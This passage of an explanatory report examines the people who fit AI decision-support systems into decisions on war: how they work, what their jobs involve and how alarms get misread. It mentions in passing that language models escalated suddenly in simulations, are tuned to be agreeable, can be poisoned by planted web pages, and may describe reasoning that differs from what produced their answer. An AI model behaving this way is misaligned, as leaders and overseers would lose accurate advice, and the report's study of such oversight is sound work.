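# Human integrators between AI decision-support systems, commanders and political leaders in decisions to use force

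## Decisions on force, AI decision support and the people in between

Armed forces and governments increasingly use artificial intelligence (AI) to advise them on whether and how to use force. The software sorts images and intercepted communications and looks for patterns in an adversary's actions. The most ambitious systems also set out what may happen next and how a government could respond. Presidents and generals seldom use these systems without help. Engineers, project managers and lawyers fit them into the organisation, while staff officers and analysts read and check the output and pass it up the chain of command. In *Integrators at war*, Müller, Chiodo and Sienknecht (2026) call the people who link the builders of such systems with the leaders who rely on them "integrators", and argue that research and public debate have mostly overlooked this group.

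### How states decide to use force

Civilian leaders usually decide whether to go to war, after a process involving military commanders, intelligence analysts, legal advisers and, in democracies, a legislature. In the United States the preparatory work normally runs through the National Security Council, which brings together the cabinet secretaries responsible for national security. Treverton (2026), who chaired the National Intelligence Council under Barack Obama, describes the routine in *How the National Security Council typically functions*. The secretaries' deputies meet as a committee, review plans, debate the options using intelligence assessments, and usually send a recommendation upwards. During both US wars in Iraq the deputies met daily.

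The Irish Times' *Netanyahu persuaded, Vance raised concerns* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times account based on anonymous interviews, traces the February 2026 decision to attack Iran meeting by meeting. On 11 February the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, made the case for a joint war to President Donald Trump in the White House Situation Room. US analysts worked overnight to assess his presentation, which they broke into four parts. They judged that the United States could kill Iran's supreme leader and cripple the country's capacity to threaten its neighbours, but that the promised uprising and change of regime were detached from reality. The CIA director, John Ratcliffe, summed up the verdict on regime change for the president as "farcical". General Dan Caine, the president's top military adviser, presented options and risks without recommending for or against. On 26 February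 the White House counsel called the plan legally permissible, and the president gave the order the next afternoon. Treverton, writing in March, had concluded that the intelligence community played no part in the decision. The later account shows that it did, although the planning group excluded the director of national intelligence.

In that room, Caine would warn about one aspect of the operation and then remark that the United States had an essentially unlimited supply of cheap precision bombs. He meant these as separate observations, but Trump appeared to think that the second cancelled the first. RUSI's *Missing Intelligence*, relying on US press reports, likewise concluded that political leaders had played down what the intelligence services told them. Leaders could misread or play down an AI system's assessment in the same way.

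Lawyers and legislators constrained the decision less than the formal process suggests. Anderson (2026), in *The Law of Going to War with Iran, Redux*, judged that the attack strained even the executive branch's own broad reading of the president's powers. According to Brookings, the administration holds that a president may act even when doing so is inconsistent with international law. Congressional leaders met Secretary of State Marco Rubio four days before the attack. According to The Nightly's *All the President's men*, officials misled lawmakers in several private sessions, including this one. The War Powers Resolution sets a 60-day limit on hostilities that Congress has not authorised. In May the White House argued that a ceasefire had stopped the clock, but legal commentators at Just Security rejected that reading.

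A state's decision to start using armed force is its *resort to force*. Decisions made while fighting, above all the choice of targets, belong to the conduct of war and fall under different rules. Erskine and Miller (2026), in *Computer says, "war"*, contrast the two as the war-room and the battlefield. The United Nations Charter, which generally prohibits force but allows exceptions, governs the resort to force, and international humanitarian law governs the conduct of war. Philosophers of just war call the two sets of principles *jus ad bellum* and *jus in bello*.

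Targeting also provides more data for a machine to learn from than decisions to start a war do. It is a cycle in which staff identify, analyse, track, vet and approve targets, and then start again. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that the attackers struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 within a month. A war, by contrast, begins only once, and Müller and colleagues point out that each decision to start one typically concerns a new enemy, and that the few earlier decisions available to train a system on may mislead in new circumstances.

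Failure is also harder to recognise in a decision to use force than in encryption, which has failed if the enemy reads the message. A government that strikes first because software classified troop movements as preparation for an attack will probably never find out whether the attack was coming. The difference is one of degree, since a forecast that an invasion will begin by a certain date can turn out wrong, and the effects of an air strike can stay unclear for months. Still, good performance at targeting is little guide to whether to fight. Steven Feldstein, a former US official, told O'Connor that current systems generate as many high-value targets as possible but do not assess whether more strikes bring strategic success.

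### What decision-support systems do

A decision-support system is software that analyses data and offers assessments, predictions or options to a person who decides. According to *Stop Saying "AI"* (2026), armed forces have used such systems since the 1970s, at first as intricate decision trees. *AI in Military Decision Support Systems* (Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang, 2024) gives a simple example of an older system, a program that calculates an aircraft's range from its fuel and speed. It follows fixed rules, and the same input always yields the same answer. Newer systems derive statistical patterns from large data sets, which makes them more adaptable but also makes it difficult to follow how they get from input to output.

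Müller and colleagues distinguish three levels of work that AI could do for a decision on the resort to force:

- **Detecting objects.** The system finds enemy vehicles in an image, a task that otherwise falls to junior staff.
- **Finding patterns.** It combines many observations and picks out regularities in an enemy's movements or communications, as trained analysts do.
- **Proposing scenarios or courses of action.** It takes in a broad range of data and sets out what is likely to happen, perhaps with a recommendation. This is the work of senior analysts.

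One system's output can be another's input, so a misread image may reach a leader as part of a confident forecast. Rhombus Power, a Silicon Valley contractor whose software draws on more than 5,000 streams of open data, made an early attempt at high-level prediction. Bajak (2024), in *U.S. intelligence agencies were using generative AI 3 years before ChatGPT*, reported that the company predicted Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine for a US government client four months ahead, with 80% certainty. The forecast was correct, but a single forecast cannot show whether events the software rates at 80% happen four times in five.

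Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, have made this third kind of work much easier to attempt. In training, a model processes vast amounts of text and adjusts its internal numbers until it predicts well which word, or part of a word, comes next. To answer a question, it assigns a probability to every possible next piece, selects one, adds it to the text and repeats the step until the answer is complete. If a planner supplies a set of intelligence reports and asks how a neighbouring state would react to a blockade, the model generates a reply from those reports and from patterns learned in training. The reply will probably read like a competent staff paper whether or not the forecast is sound.

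Erskine and Miller stress that such models generate text according to its probability, not its truth, so the same process produces both true and false statements. This describes how the models work better than it describes how accurate their output is. Developers also train models on problems with checkable answers, such as those in mathematics and programming, which makes correct output more likely. There is no comparable way to check whether an attack would deter an adversary.

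The role an organisation gives a model determines what happens to its output. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) separates chatbots that advise people, systems that suggest courses of action but cannot carry them out, and agents with authority to act. Only the advisory uses count as decision support. Erskine and Miller treat automated self-defence, in which a machine could itself start hostilities, as a separate way AI might lead a state into war.

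### Developers, integrators and users

Müller and colleagues sort the people around an AI system by what they do with it. Developers are the software engineers, data scientists and machine-learning specialists who create it. Users rely on its output and include political and military leaders and their legal, strategic, policy and intelligence advisers. Integrators fit the system into the existing structures of government and armed forces and make sure users can interpret its output. They may be project managers, systems engineers, lawyers or experts in human factors, the study of how people work with machines. People with the same job title can belong to different groups. For example, one lawyer may check that a company can legally build a system, and another that a ministry can legally use it. A few very experienced people belong to two or all three groups.

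Integrators are in what has been called a "sandwich position" between developers and users. Developers often have little or no training in politics or military affairs, users often have little training in technology, and integrators have to understand both.

This scheme is ambiguous about advisers, staff officers and analysts. Its integrators mainly fit systems into organisations, and it counts the adviser who briefs a president as a user. Yet all three groups also stand between the machine and the leader when a decision is made. In a speech covered by Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026), the CIA's deputy director, Michael Ellis, announced plans to give analysts AI "coworkers" that will help draft key judgements. An analyst who accepts such a draft and sends it on is mediating AI output, whatever their job title. *The Quiet Cognitive Coup of Generative AI* (2026),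 an article in the CIA's journal, warns that analysts may give too much weight to authoritative-sounding text and spread an illusion of understanding as they share their work. Someone also has to answer the leader's questions. Linda Weissgold, formerly the CIA's deputy director for analysis, told Bajak that no president would ever accept "the black box just told me so" as an explanation.

"Integrator" here means the people who fit a system into the organisation and those who interpret its output for a decision-maker. Where a point concerns only the second group, they are called staff officers, analysts or advisers.

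### Four complications

Erskine and Miller expect four complications when AI enters decisions on war, one of which is the displacement of human judgement. States interpret each other's intentions by assuming that people, with human fears and restraint, are making the choices on the other side, an assumption that may not hold when machines are involved. The legal scholar Ashley Deeks, whose work they discuss, imagines an autonomous underwater vehicle that cannot interpret a warning shot and so contributes to an unintended escalation. Decision support carries a milder form of the same risk if leaders adopt its recommendations without question, or if events move too fast for them to question it.

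Another complication is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. It can make decision-makers less likely to use their own expertise and, over time, less able to. Yarhi-Milo (2026), in *What Happens When AI Is the President's Advisor?*, adds that AI may repeat leaders' own assumptions back to them with the authority of objective analysis.

Another problem is opacity, the difficulty of finding out why a system gave a particular output. Citizens and other states expect a government to justify going to war, but it may be unable to do so if it cannot reconstruct the advice it acted on. If the war proves illegal or unjust, opacity also makes it hard to say who should be held responsible.

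The remaining complication is organisational, since AI may change chains of command and the routines through which a state deliberates, for better or worse. Müller and colleagues place their study of integrators under this heading. Erskine and Miller give the example of the United States, where 18 intelligence organisations could each run their own AI systems and present the president with competing assessments during a crisis.

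Some of their collaborators are more hopeful. The philosopher Karina Vold suggests that decision support could help tired commanders by narrowing and ranking their options. Nicholas Wheeler and Marcus Holmes argue that AI might help leaders in a nuclear crisis see that an adversary is acting out of fear. Their brief, part of the policy report *AI, Automated Systems, and Resort-to-Force Decision Making* that Erskine compiled, relies on theory and on thought experiments about past crises, including the Cuban Missile Crisis. Much of the case for the complications is also theoretical.

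### What is publicly known

Erskine and Miller call the direct use of AI in decisions to go to war speculative, although they consider it imminent and see its beginnings. The Iran decision offers little evidence of such use. No AI system appears in the long account of the February meetings. But the account does not cover the tools that analysts used on the night of 11 February, so AI could have shaped the assessment they delivered the next day.

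AI's indirect influence through intelligence work is better documented. By 2024 thousands of analysts across the US intelligence agencies were using Osiris, a CIA-built system that summarises open sources and answers questions about them. Ellis said in April 2026 that the CIA had run more than 300 AI projects the year before and had used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time. Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) reported that no person helped write it. In June a presidential memorandum directed national security agencies to adopt AI faster, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*. None of this shows that an AI assessment has ever swayed a decision for or against war.

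Evidence about AI in the conduct of war is much richer. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reported that senior US officials have openly said the Pentagon relied on the Maven Smart System to identify priority targets in Iran and help choose the weapons. Maven is the Pentagon's main AI-enabled software for intelligence, targeting and planning. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) names systems used in two other wars. Israel has used Gospel and Lavender in Gaza to recommend targets and search databases of suspected combatants, and Ukraine uses Delta, GisArta and Kropyva to combine battlefield data and obtain recommendations.

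Even here, there is less public information about the steps closest to the decision. According to a Wall Street Journal report cited in *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?* (Olson, 2026), US Central Command used Claude, a language model made by Anthropic, for intelligence assessments, target identification and battle simulations during the strikes on Iran. The Soufan Center (2026) noted that how it did so remains secret. Nadibaidze and colleagues had the same problem in all their cases, because an outsider without privileged access can hardly establish what part a system played in a particular use of force.

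## Who integrators are and what they do, from first requirement to shutdown

Integrators fit AI decision-support systems into military headquarters. They are officers, engineers, lawyers and project managers, some employed by contractors, and few have "integrator" in their job title. Armed forces advertise these jobs openly, although they disclose little about what an AI system contributed to a particular strike. The work starts well before there is any software to install.

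### Posts and employers

The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office appears to lead integration in the US military, according to Müller and colleagues. It absorbed the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center in 2022. The armed services and intelligence agencies also have their own developers and integrators, and even with a central office, there may be no one who oversees them all.

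The US Army has begun to train its own specialists. On 31 October 2025 it created an officer specialty in AI and machine learning, coded 49B. DefenseScoop (2025) reported that officers with at least a few years' service could apply between 5 January and 6 February 2026 to transfer into it. According to MOAA's *Army Stands Up AI, Machine-Learning Career Field for Officers*, those chosen get graduate-level training and practice with AI-enabled systems, and the Army planned to move them into the specialty by the end of the 2026 fiscal year. An Army spokesman quoted in CDO Magazine's *US Army Introduces New AI/ML Career Opportunities for Officers* (2026) called them "a dedicated cadre of in-house experts" who would integrate AI across the Army's fighting functions.

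Britain has put many of the duties in writing. The UK Ministry of Defence's directive *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), which covers all defence projects that include AI, requires each major defence organisation to appoint a Responsible AI Senior Officer. By October 2025 there were 17 of them, in bodies ranging from the Army to the steelmaker Sheffield Forgemasters. These officers are overseers, not integrators. The ministry's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025) describes their role as strategic and says that they do not develop, test or certify systems themselves, but make sure that somebody does and report on it every year. Large or ethically risky projects should also have an ethics manager, a job that a safety or quality manager may take on. The nearest British equivalent to an integrator is probably the working-level Responsible AI Officer, a post that some organisations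 have tried out. These officers pass on new guidance, report incidents and take problems to the senior officer.

NATO's vacancy notices give a better idea of the daily work. *Integrator/Architect JISR & Awareness Caps*, a 2025 notice, is a rare example of a job title that includes the word "integrator". The post dealt with intelligence and surveillance at Allied Command Transformation, which develops the alliance's future capabilities. *Staff Officer (Data Scientist)* was for a post in an operations branch at NATO's command in Brunssum, in the Netherlands. The data scientist builds and runs the connections that carry data from NATO databases and outside providers into NATO's version of the Maven Smart System. The branch keeps watch around the clock in peacetime, crisis and conflict, so the data scientist's choices affect what commanders see before a war as well as during one. Another notice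 was for a coordinator to keep AI projects aligned between the transformation command, the operational headquarters and the political headquarters. At NCIA, the alliance's communications and information agency, an engineer fits data from surveillance sensors into NATO networks.

Some integrators come from contractors. One contractor, Navanti, advertised for an "Artificial Intelligence Integrator" with a focus on wargaming at NATO in Norfolk, Virginia, though the advertisement said the post was not yet funded. The UK Ministry of Defence is building teams that mix its own staff with contractors. It has found that successful projects combine technical staff with project managers and legal, ethical, commercial and cyber specialists. Its directive adds human-factors work, which is compulsory when a team develops or buys military capability.

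Qualified people are hard to find. When the ministry issued its directive in November 2024, it had no set competency profiles for any AI-specific role. A year later, all its Responsible AI Senior Officers said the supply of suitably qualified and experienced staff was a problem, and the ministry called it the most significant one. Müller and colleagues found hardly any education aimed at integrators, and expect many engineers who take such jobs to lack the knowledge they need.

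All these posts are in armed forces, defence organisations or alliance headquarters. In *Technology and tactics*, Assaad and Williams (2026) also know of no use of AI decision support in decisions to resort to force, beyond intelligence work. For now, then, an integrator is most likely to affect these decisions indirectly, by shaping the intelligence that reaches the people who brief the leader.

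### From agreeing the problem to switching off

Müller and colleagues outline how integration should proceed for a system that advises on war. A UK Ministry of Defence directive prescribes many of the same steps for defence AI in general, but assigns the duties to project teams and managers and has no separate category of integrator. A later British handbook on defence AI, summarised by the law firm Burges Salmon, also follows a system through its life. None of this is evidence of what teams actually do. The ministry describes its directive as an "aiming point or ideal end state", because many of the supporting tools were unfinished. Iain Overton, a critic whom Müller and colleagues cite, called the directive "a doctrine of process, not prohibition".

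Assaad and Williams describe an imaginary system in which sensors spread over a wide area monitor for missile launches, weapons fire and unusual traffic on strategic routes. One set of models flags departures from peacetime conditions, and another searches intelligence data, media reports and transcripts for anything unusual. Together, these models produce a threat analysis for the leader. A third set combines that analysis with data on geography, military resources and the adversary's movements, and suggests how to use force effectively. The leader also has human advisers and can ignore the system's output.

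**Agreeing the problem.** The work might begin with a complaint that warnings reach the prime minister too late, and a minister's hope that AI could speed them up. The integrator asks which decision the software should inform, whether analysts or simpler software could do the job, and whether the system could run in places with few resources. The result is a statement of purpose that leaders, analysts and developers accept. In Britain, an ethical risk assessment accompanies the statement and determines who must approve the project. The ministry's Second Permanent Under Secretary or, exceptionally, ministers must approve projects with the gravest risks. According to Müller and colleagues, users in this field often cannot say what they want from a system, except that it should give the right advice. Without more detail, the developer has to decide alone what "right" means.

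**Specifying the system.** The integrator works with developers and users to turn the statement of purpose into detailed requirements. For the warning system, these would include which regions and events it covers, how many false alarms the government can tolerate, and how the screen shows uncertainty. Each requirement should include a way to show that the system meets it. Programmers can usually trace a requirement in ordinary software to particular lines of code, but they often can't do this with a trained model, because its behaviour comes largely from its data. The UK Ministry of Defence therefore requires teams to show that the training method and the data together achieve the intent of the requirement.

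The developers receive the finished specification, and it will mislead them if users had no part in it. Müller and colleagues cite a 2003 US military experiment in which users of a planning aid kept asking for one simple way to enter a statement and avoided the tool's flexible but complicated method. A team that first meets its users on delivery day learns about such preferences when changes are expensive.

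**Choosing data.** Once the integrator knows what the system must recognise, they find out from the intelligence services what data exist and who may use them. British teams must keep separate data sets for training the model, for the developers' own tests, and for verification by a separate team, and must record where the data came from. The data should be relevant, complete, accurate and balanced. Balancing them can mean including a rare event more often than it occurs in the real world. The data go to the developers with a record of their origin and gaps.

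In Assaad and Williams's example, this step has gone wrong. The model that tracks the adversary was trained on civilian data gathered and labelled in peacetime, so the data probably doesn't show how this adversary behaves on the brink of war. The model could be wrong about both where enemy forces are and what they will do next, and the government might then use force unnecessarily and without effect. Assaad and Williams modelled this flaw on Lavender, the Israeli targeting system. A careful integrator could have spotted the mismatch, but could not have supplied data from the war, because it has not happened. The integrator could still usefully pass on a warning or advise dropping this part of the system.

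**Testing.** When the trained model arrives with the supplier's own results, it must be checked against both the specification and the users' needs. British teams must test it across the conditions it was built for, including borderline cases, and show that it behaves safely outside them. The person who will accept the risk gets a report on where the system works and where it does not.

The British approach relies heavily on this step. The ministry concedes that explaining a single output may be impossible, but argues that testing can still establish how well a system performs and how risky it is. Assaad and Williams object that, for decisions on war, a realistic test may not be possible until a leader has decided and the consequences have arrived. Their objection applies less to systems that recognise missile launches, which engineers can test against recordings, than to systems that suggest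 strategies, which they cannot test this way. The British directive covers such cases by forbidding teams to adopt AI where gaps in assurance leave too much risk.

The screens and menus are also hard to test. Web companies can show two versions of a page to large groups of people and compare the results, but a system for heads of government has only a handful of users, who leave office after a few years. An integrator can observe them in an exercise, but the sample will be tiny. If nobody tests the system, users will first discover its faults in a crisis.

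**Fitting the output beside other sources.** The integrator decides where the tested system's output enters the organisation's existing briefing routine, who compares it with other intelligence and how staff label it. Without these decisions, two errors are likely. The first is double counting. The imaginary system reads intelligence reports, so if an analyst later cites one of those reports as confirmation of the system's warning, a single source looks like two. The second is mixing information from different times. Assaad and Williams note that sensor data and human reports arrive with different delays, so a threat analysis may combine several past moments and describe none of them correctly. Labelling each item with its time and source would reduce both errors.

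The UK Ministry of Defence adds that where AI supports important or risky decisions, a relevant expert should check the output. It also requires teams to analyse any difference between where they tested a system and where it will run. At this point the integrator hands on a written routine that names the people involved.

**Training users.** Training builds on the test report and the routine. Operators learn what the output means, when it is unreliable and how to work without it. The British directive also calls for training the people who decide whether to use the system, and for practising unusual cases that force a team back to its older methods. NATO exercises could be one setting for such practice. The alliance's Joint Warfare Centre in Norway is building a data science team to bring new technology into its exercises, according to NATO's *Staff Officer (2030 Digitalisation - Cloud Artificial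 Intelligence Architect)*, a 2026 vacancy notice.

Heads of government are unlikely to take a training course. Müller and colleagues instead propose facilitated discussions between integrators and users, during integration and for as long as the system runs. Without such contact, a leader may mistake a ranking of options for a forecast or treat the absence of a warning as proof of safety. Assaad and Williams argue that training can teach people how far to trust a system only in situations that trainers can describe in advance, and they doubt that a decision on war is one of them.

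**Maintaining it.** Once the system is running, the integrator receives fault reports, the developer's updates, and performance figures that show whether accuracy is holding up. The integrator must also watch for changes in the outside world, because some of the training data becomes obsolete when an adversary buys new launchers or moves troops by different roads. After an update, British teams must test old abilities as well as new ones, since further training can make a model lose an ability it had. Developers get a list of faults, and users get a notice of what has changed. Assaad and Williams recommend deciding in advance which events should trigger a new safety review.

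A system can end up with no one responsible for it when it moves from the organisation that built it to the one that uses it. In Britain the outgoing senior officer must make sure that the new organisation has people accountable for the system, and the incoming officer must understand and accept the risk. If the government's contract covers only the finished model, without access to the data and algorithms behind it, government staff may be unable to repair the model.

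**Planning for shutdown.** A British team must stop using a system that behaves outside acceptable bounds until the right level of management has reviewed it. Systems also go out of use when hardware ages or a supplier drops a product, and the directive lists obsolescence among the things to plan for at the outset. The integrator needs a list of everything that depends on the system. In the imaginary case, the threat analysis feeds the software that suggests strategies, so switching off only the analysis would leave that software working from stale input. The integrator uses the list to prepare a plan that names who may order the shutdown, who must be told and which staff take over the work. Without a plan, commanders may keep a faulty system running because nobody remembers how to manage without it.

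### Midway and the Yemen chat

Müller and colleagues illustrate failed integration with cases that don't involve AI. In one, US codebreakers in 1942 believed the letters "AF" in Japanese naval messages stood for Midway, an American-held atoll in the Pacific. The Americans broadcast a false report that Midway was short of water. The Japanese then reported in their messages that AF was running low on water, which confirmed that Midway was the target of a coming attack. The Japanese navy lost the battle. Müller and colleagues blame the repeated use of the same codeword, and think better integration, including better education of users, might have prevented it.

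However, the trick worked only because the Americans could already read enough of the traffic to find "AF" in it. More codewords would have made the target harder to identify but left the underlying leak open. Japan failed because its procedures were bad and it trusted the cipher too much. A good integrator might have challenged both, but nothing in this account suggests that Japan lacked people to set its code procedures, so the case does not show that integrators were missing.

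The second case, which is closer to the subject, is from March 2025, when senior US officials discussed a forthcoming military operation in Yemen in a group chat on Signal, a publicly available encrypted messaging app. One official unknowingly added the journalist Jeffrey Goldberg, who followed the discussion as it happened, because an automatic contact suggestion had saved a wrong number on the official's iPhone. The encryption worked, but nothing checked that a number belonged to the person named. Müller and colleagues say that well-trained integrators would have noticed the danger if anyone had involved them in the decision to use the app.

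That is plausible, and here nobody seems to have fitted the tool to its purpose. But the US government already had secure rooms and networks for such conversations, with staff to run them, and the officials bypassed them. Müller and colleagues agree that the discussion did not belong on Signal. More integrators would have helped only if the officials had asked them and accepted an inconvenient answer. Officials face the same temptation to bypass secure systems with language models, since they can open a public chatbot on the same phone.

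### The ten pillars and an off-the-shelf language model

Müller and colleagues offer integrators a checklist of ten "pillars of responsible AI integration", adapted from a manifesto that Chiodo and Müller wrote for mathematical work in general. The manifesto has about 25 further questions under each pillar. Müller and colleagues describe the pillars as "tried and tested in industry, research and teaching", but report no trial in a government.

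In the preprint of their article, Müller and colleagues list questions for developers, integrators and users in a table and rate how well each group can handle them. They base the ratings on their own experience of working with mathematicians and AI experts. Developers are rated weakest on the purpose of the system, the range of perspectives, ways of detecting errors, politics and emergencies, and users on handling and interpreting output. Integrators get the lowest rating only for emergencies. These ratings are hard to reconcile with the researchers' view that many people hired as integrators lack the necessary knowledge, so the ratings probably describe what a well-prepared integrator could do.

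To illustrate the pillars, the authors imagine a government that adopts an off-the-shelf language model for summaries, translation, analysis and recommendations that bear on the resort to force. Such models are cheap and run without special training, so a ministry short of time might well choose one. The first nine pillars lead to these questions and actions:

1. *Initialisation.* Should the government use such a model for this purpose at all? Its developers did not design it for decisions on war, and in early simulations some models escalated suddenly. The integrator compares it with a model built in-house and with the existing process without one, and may advise against going ahead.

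2. *Diversity and perspectives.* Whose outlook has the model absorbed, and who will be using it? A general model may misread news from the country in question, because nobody adjusted it to that country's language and politics. The integrator looks into the model's origins and the users' technical skills, and tells the users where it is likely to mislead them.

3. *Handling data and development.* What text did the model learn from? Accounts of successful wars may be over-represented, and some of the material may be fiction. An adversary could also publish millions of web pages with the message that nobody should ever attack it. The integrator finds out what is known about the training data and whether any rule forbids using them for this purpose.

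4. *Data manipulation and output inference.* How far can the government change the model? It can fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller, specialised set of documents such as laws and past decisions. The core model stays the same, and so do many of its biases. The integrator therefore adds human checks, and keeps them simple enough that a powerful user will not bypass them.

5. *Interpretation of the problem and its technical solution.* Is the model good at what an adviser on war has to do? Developers tune such models to be agreeable and convincing, whereas an adviser must sometimes tell a leader that an attack would be unnecessary or out of proportion. The integrator examines how the model behaves on such questions and whether fine-tuning helps. It also has to remain pleasant to use, or officials will go back to the public version.

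6. *Communication and documentation.* What must users know, and what record must remain? The integrator logs everything that goes into and comes out of the model, and writes down every change to it. Users learn in which situations it cannot perform properly, nuclear escalation among them, and that it may give a confident wrong answer when it does not know.

7. *Falsifiability and feedback loops.* How would anyone discover that a recommendation was wrong? The integrator can set the model up to support its advice with facts that a person can verify. This exposes false premises, though a forecast built on true ones may still fail. If the adversary also uses a language model, the two could drive each other towards war, so the integrator may limit how fast the government acts on the output.

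8. *Explainability and safe AI.* Which factors did the model leave out? The integrator has it list what it considered, and builds separate software that compares its advice with military, political and legal doctrine. The list is not proof, because a model's account of its reasoning can differ from the process that produced the answer.

9. *Technical artefacts and processes have politics.* Whose interests might the model favour? The integrator checks who owns it and where it comes from, and rules out suppliers under an adversary's influence. Even a safe foreign model may be unacceptable to voters, in which case leaders might reject it in public and consult it in private.

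The tenth pillar, emergency response strategies, concerns what to do if the model fails or its advice leads towards an unnecessary war.

Several of these actions lie outside an integrator's control. Only the developer knows in full what went into the training data. The seventh pillar also includes finding out whether an adversary relies on a language model, for which a government would need its intelligence services. The answer to the first question may be no, but the integrator can only recommend against using the model, and a leader may insist on it anyway.

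British rules would make this example difficult from the start. The UK Ministry of Defence requires teams to document the provenance of all training and test data. Before a team reuses an existing model, the person who owns the risk must have adequate information on the model's assumptions, known errors and weaknesses. Commercial developers seldom publish their training data in full, so a strict reading would exclude most off-the-shelf language models at the third pillar. The ministry does allow some flexibility. Teams that cannot yet meet a requirement should understand the risk and plan how to comply.

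## How an AI system's output becomes advice to a commander or a head of government

Several people rewrite an AI system's warning before it reaches a head of government. An analyst checks the output, staff officers condense it, a commander forms a view of it, and someone briefs the leader. No published record follows a real AI assessment through all these stages. This section therefore uses an invented warning to illustrate each stage, and older cases to show how the same steps have gone wrong when people passed on alarms and forecasts with simple computers or none.

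Suppose a government runs software that watches a hostile neighbour for preparations to attack. One week it raises an alarm because satellite images show fuel trucks and field hospitals near the border, and military radio traffic has changed.

### The output and the analyst's check

The software produces the label "attack preparations", a score of 0.97, and a list of the images and messages that contributed most. This output omits any context the developers did not build in, such as the fact that the neighbour's army holds an exercise every autumn. The score looks like a probability, but readers can treat it as one only if the developers have checked that about 97 in 100 past cases with that score were real attack preparations. The developers, or an integrator who has read the test results, could notice when someone wrongly treats the score as a probability, but hardly anyone further up the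 chain could.

The analyst adds context to the system's output. In June 2025 Iran answered US air strikes by firing missiles at an American base in Qatar, but it gave warning first and killed nobody. Software that only counts launches would record an attack on a US base, while an analyst who knew about the warning could explain the attack as a sign that Iran wanted to end the exchange. In the policy report compiled by Erskine, the sociologist Jenny Davis argues that such work needs "experts-in-the-loop", people who know the adversary or military affairs, and that staff with mainly technical skills are not enough.

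The analyst also discards material, such as blurred images and reports that repeat each other. This is the best stage to catch a wrong input, because the analyst can open the image and see that the "field hospital" is a row of market tents. But analysts usually cannot see how the software weighed the images, and they may not know how often its alarms are false. The integrator has to supply that rate, which is easy to get wrong.

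### What "99% accurate" means

Suppose the software flags 99% of real attack preparations and gives a false alarm in 1% of quiet weeks. Suppose also that the neighbour really prepares to attack in one week in 10,000. Over a million weeks, the results would look like this:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weeks with real preparations | 99 | 1 | 100 |
| Quiet weeks | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |
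| All weeks | 10,098 | 989,902 | 1,000,000 |

Of the 10,098 alarms, 99 are real, which is just under 1%. The same result follows from Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability on new evidence:

(0.99 × 0.0001) ÷ (0.99 × 0.0001 + 0.01 × 0.9999) ≈ 0.0098

If the neighbour is preparing an attack in only one week in 10,000, an alarm from a "99% accurate" system has a 1% chance of being real. Quiet weeks are so common that even a small error rate produces far more false alarms than real ones. A leader who hears the alarm will probably conclude that an attack is 99% likely, but 99% is how often the alarm sounds when the neighbour is preparing an attack. Accuracy is a poor measure here anyway, since a system that never raised an alarm would be right in 99.99% of weeks.

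The integrator should therefore tell the leader how likely it is that this alarm is real, and how much the chance that an attack is being prepared has changed. The integrator might say: "The system has raised an alarm. It does this about once every two years, and we think about one alarm in 100 is real. The chance that they are preparing an attack has risen from roughly one in 10,000 to roughly one in 100. We are checking with sources the system does not use." The leader would then know that the alarm is probably false, but that the danger is about a hundred times greater than before the alarm.

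The answer depends heavily on the starting figure. If relations have worsened enough that analysts expect real preparations in one week in 100, the same alarm is right half the time. At one week in ten, it is right about 92% of the time. Choosing the figure requires a judgement about the neighbour's politics, which the software cannot make. Reasonable analysts could differ by a factor of ten, so the integrator should show the result for more than one starting figure. False alarms may also become more frequent in a crisis, when armies move more.

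Nobody could have measured the 99% detection rate on real events, because there have not been hundreds of comparable preparations for attack. The defence analyst Paul Scharre, quoted in Breaking Defense (2025), makes this point about nuclear war, for which there are no training data. A detection rate for such a system comes from simulations, and the briefer should say so.

The problem is much smaller once a war has begun. Between 2019 and 2021, US special forces officers and contractors in Afghanistan used software called Raven Sentry to predict insurgent attacks, reportedly with 70% accuracy. Attacks there were frequent, so even a mediocre system's warnings had a fair chance of being right. A commander who has learned to trust alarms in a war could easily trust them too much in peacetime.

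If a second sensor with the same error rates also raises an alarm, and its errors are independent of the first sensor's, the chance of real preparations rises from 1% to about 50%. A third such alarm raises it to about 99%. But if all three systems read the same satellite images, they may all make the same mistake, and the extra alarms add little.

### Petrov's false alarm

On the night of 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at a Soviet command centre south of Moscow that monitored early-warning satellites. The system reported that the United States had launched a nuclear missile, and then four more. It gave the alarm its highest reliability rating. Petrov had a few minutes to tell his superiors whether the attack was real, and he reported a malfunction.

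He later explained his reasons in interviews. He expected an American first strike to involve hundreds of missiles, so an attack with only five made little sense to him. The satellite system was new and he did not fully trust it. Ground radar, which would have picked up the missiles some minutes later, showed nothing. Investigators later concluded that the satellites had registered sunlight reflected off high clouds as missile launches.

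Petrov did roughly what the calculation above requires. He started from the view that a surprise attack was very unlikely, asked whether the alarm fitted an attack better than a fault, and looked for a source that could not fail in the same way. He was far from certain, and thirty years later he put the odds at about even. The reliability rating did not help him because it described the quality of the signal, not whether there was a war.

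Petrov had no authority to launch missiles, and nobody knows what his superiors would have done with a different report, though popular accounts often credit him with preventing a nuclear war. *AI In The Line Of Fire* cites the incident, along with false alarms in 1979 and 1995, as evidence that human judgement is irreplaceable, and suggests that an AI system in charge might have caused a disaster. That depends on what the system's designers had put into it. Software that took account of the rarity of attacks, the number of missiles and the lack of radar confirmation could have reached Petrov's conclusion, whereas an officer who simply passed on the reliability rating would not have.

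### The staff summary and its words

In the invented case, a staff officer must fit the alarm into half a page with six other subjects. The officer adds a headline and decides how high on the page to put the item. The officer first cuts the error rates, the starting figure and any disagreement among analysts. The remaining text might be "attack preparations are possible". The analyst could notice that this is too weak or too strong, but only if the officer sends the text back for checking before passing it up.

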